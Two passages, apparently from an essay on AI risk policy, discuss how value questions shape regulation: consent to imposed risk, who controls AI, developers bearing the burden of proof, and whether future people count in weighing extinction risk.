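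Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same forecasts. People differ over whether a company may expose others to a small risk without their consent, and over how much control of AI to give a government or a few large companies in return for safety. Who should bear the burden of proof is partly a question of values too. But one practical reason to place it on developers is that whoever creates a danger usually has most of the information about it, as Judge Christopher Weeramantry argued in a 1995 case about French nuclear tests.

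Whether to count future people is a question of values, and it can matter as much as any fact about the ceiling. Extinction is an immense but finite loss if an official counts only people alive today, and counting everyone who might live later makes the loss larger by a factor that nobody can state with confidence. As the calculations of acceptable extinction risk show, two people can agree on every technical fact about an AI system and still disagree about whether to wait eight months or 29 years.
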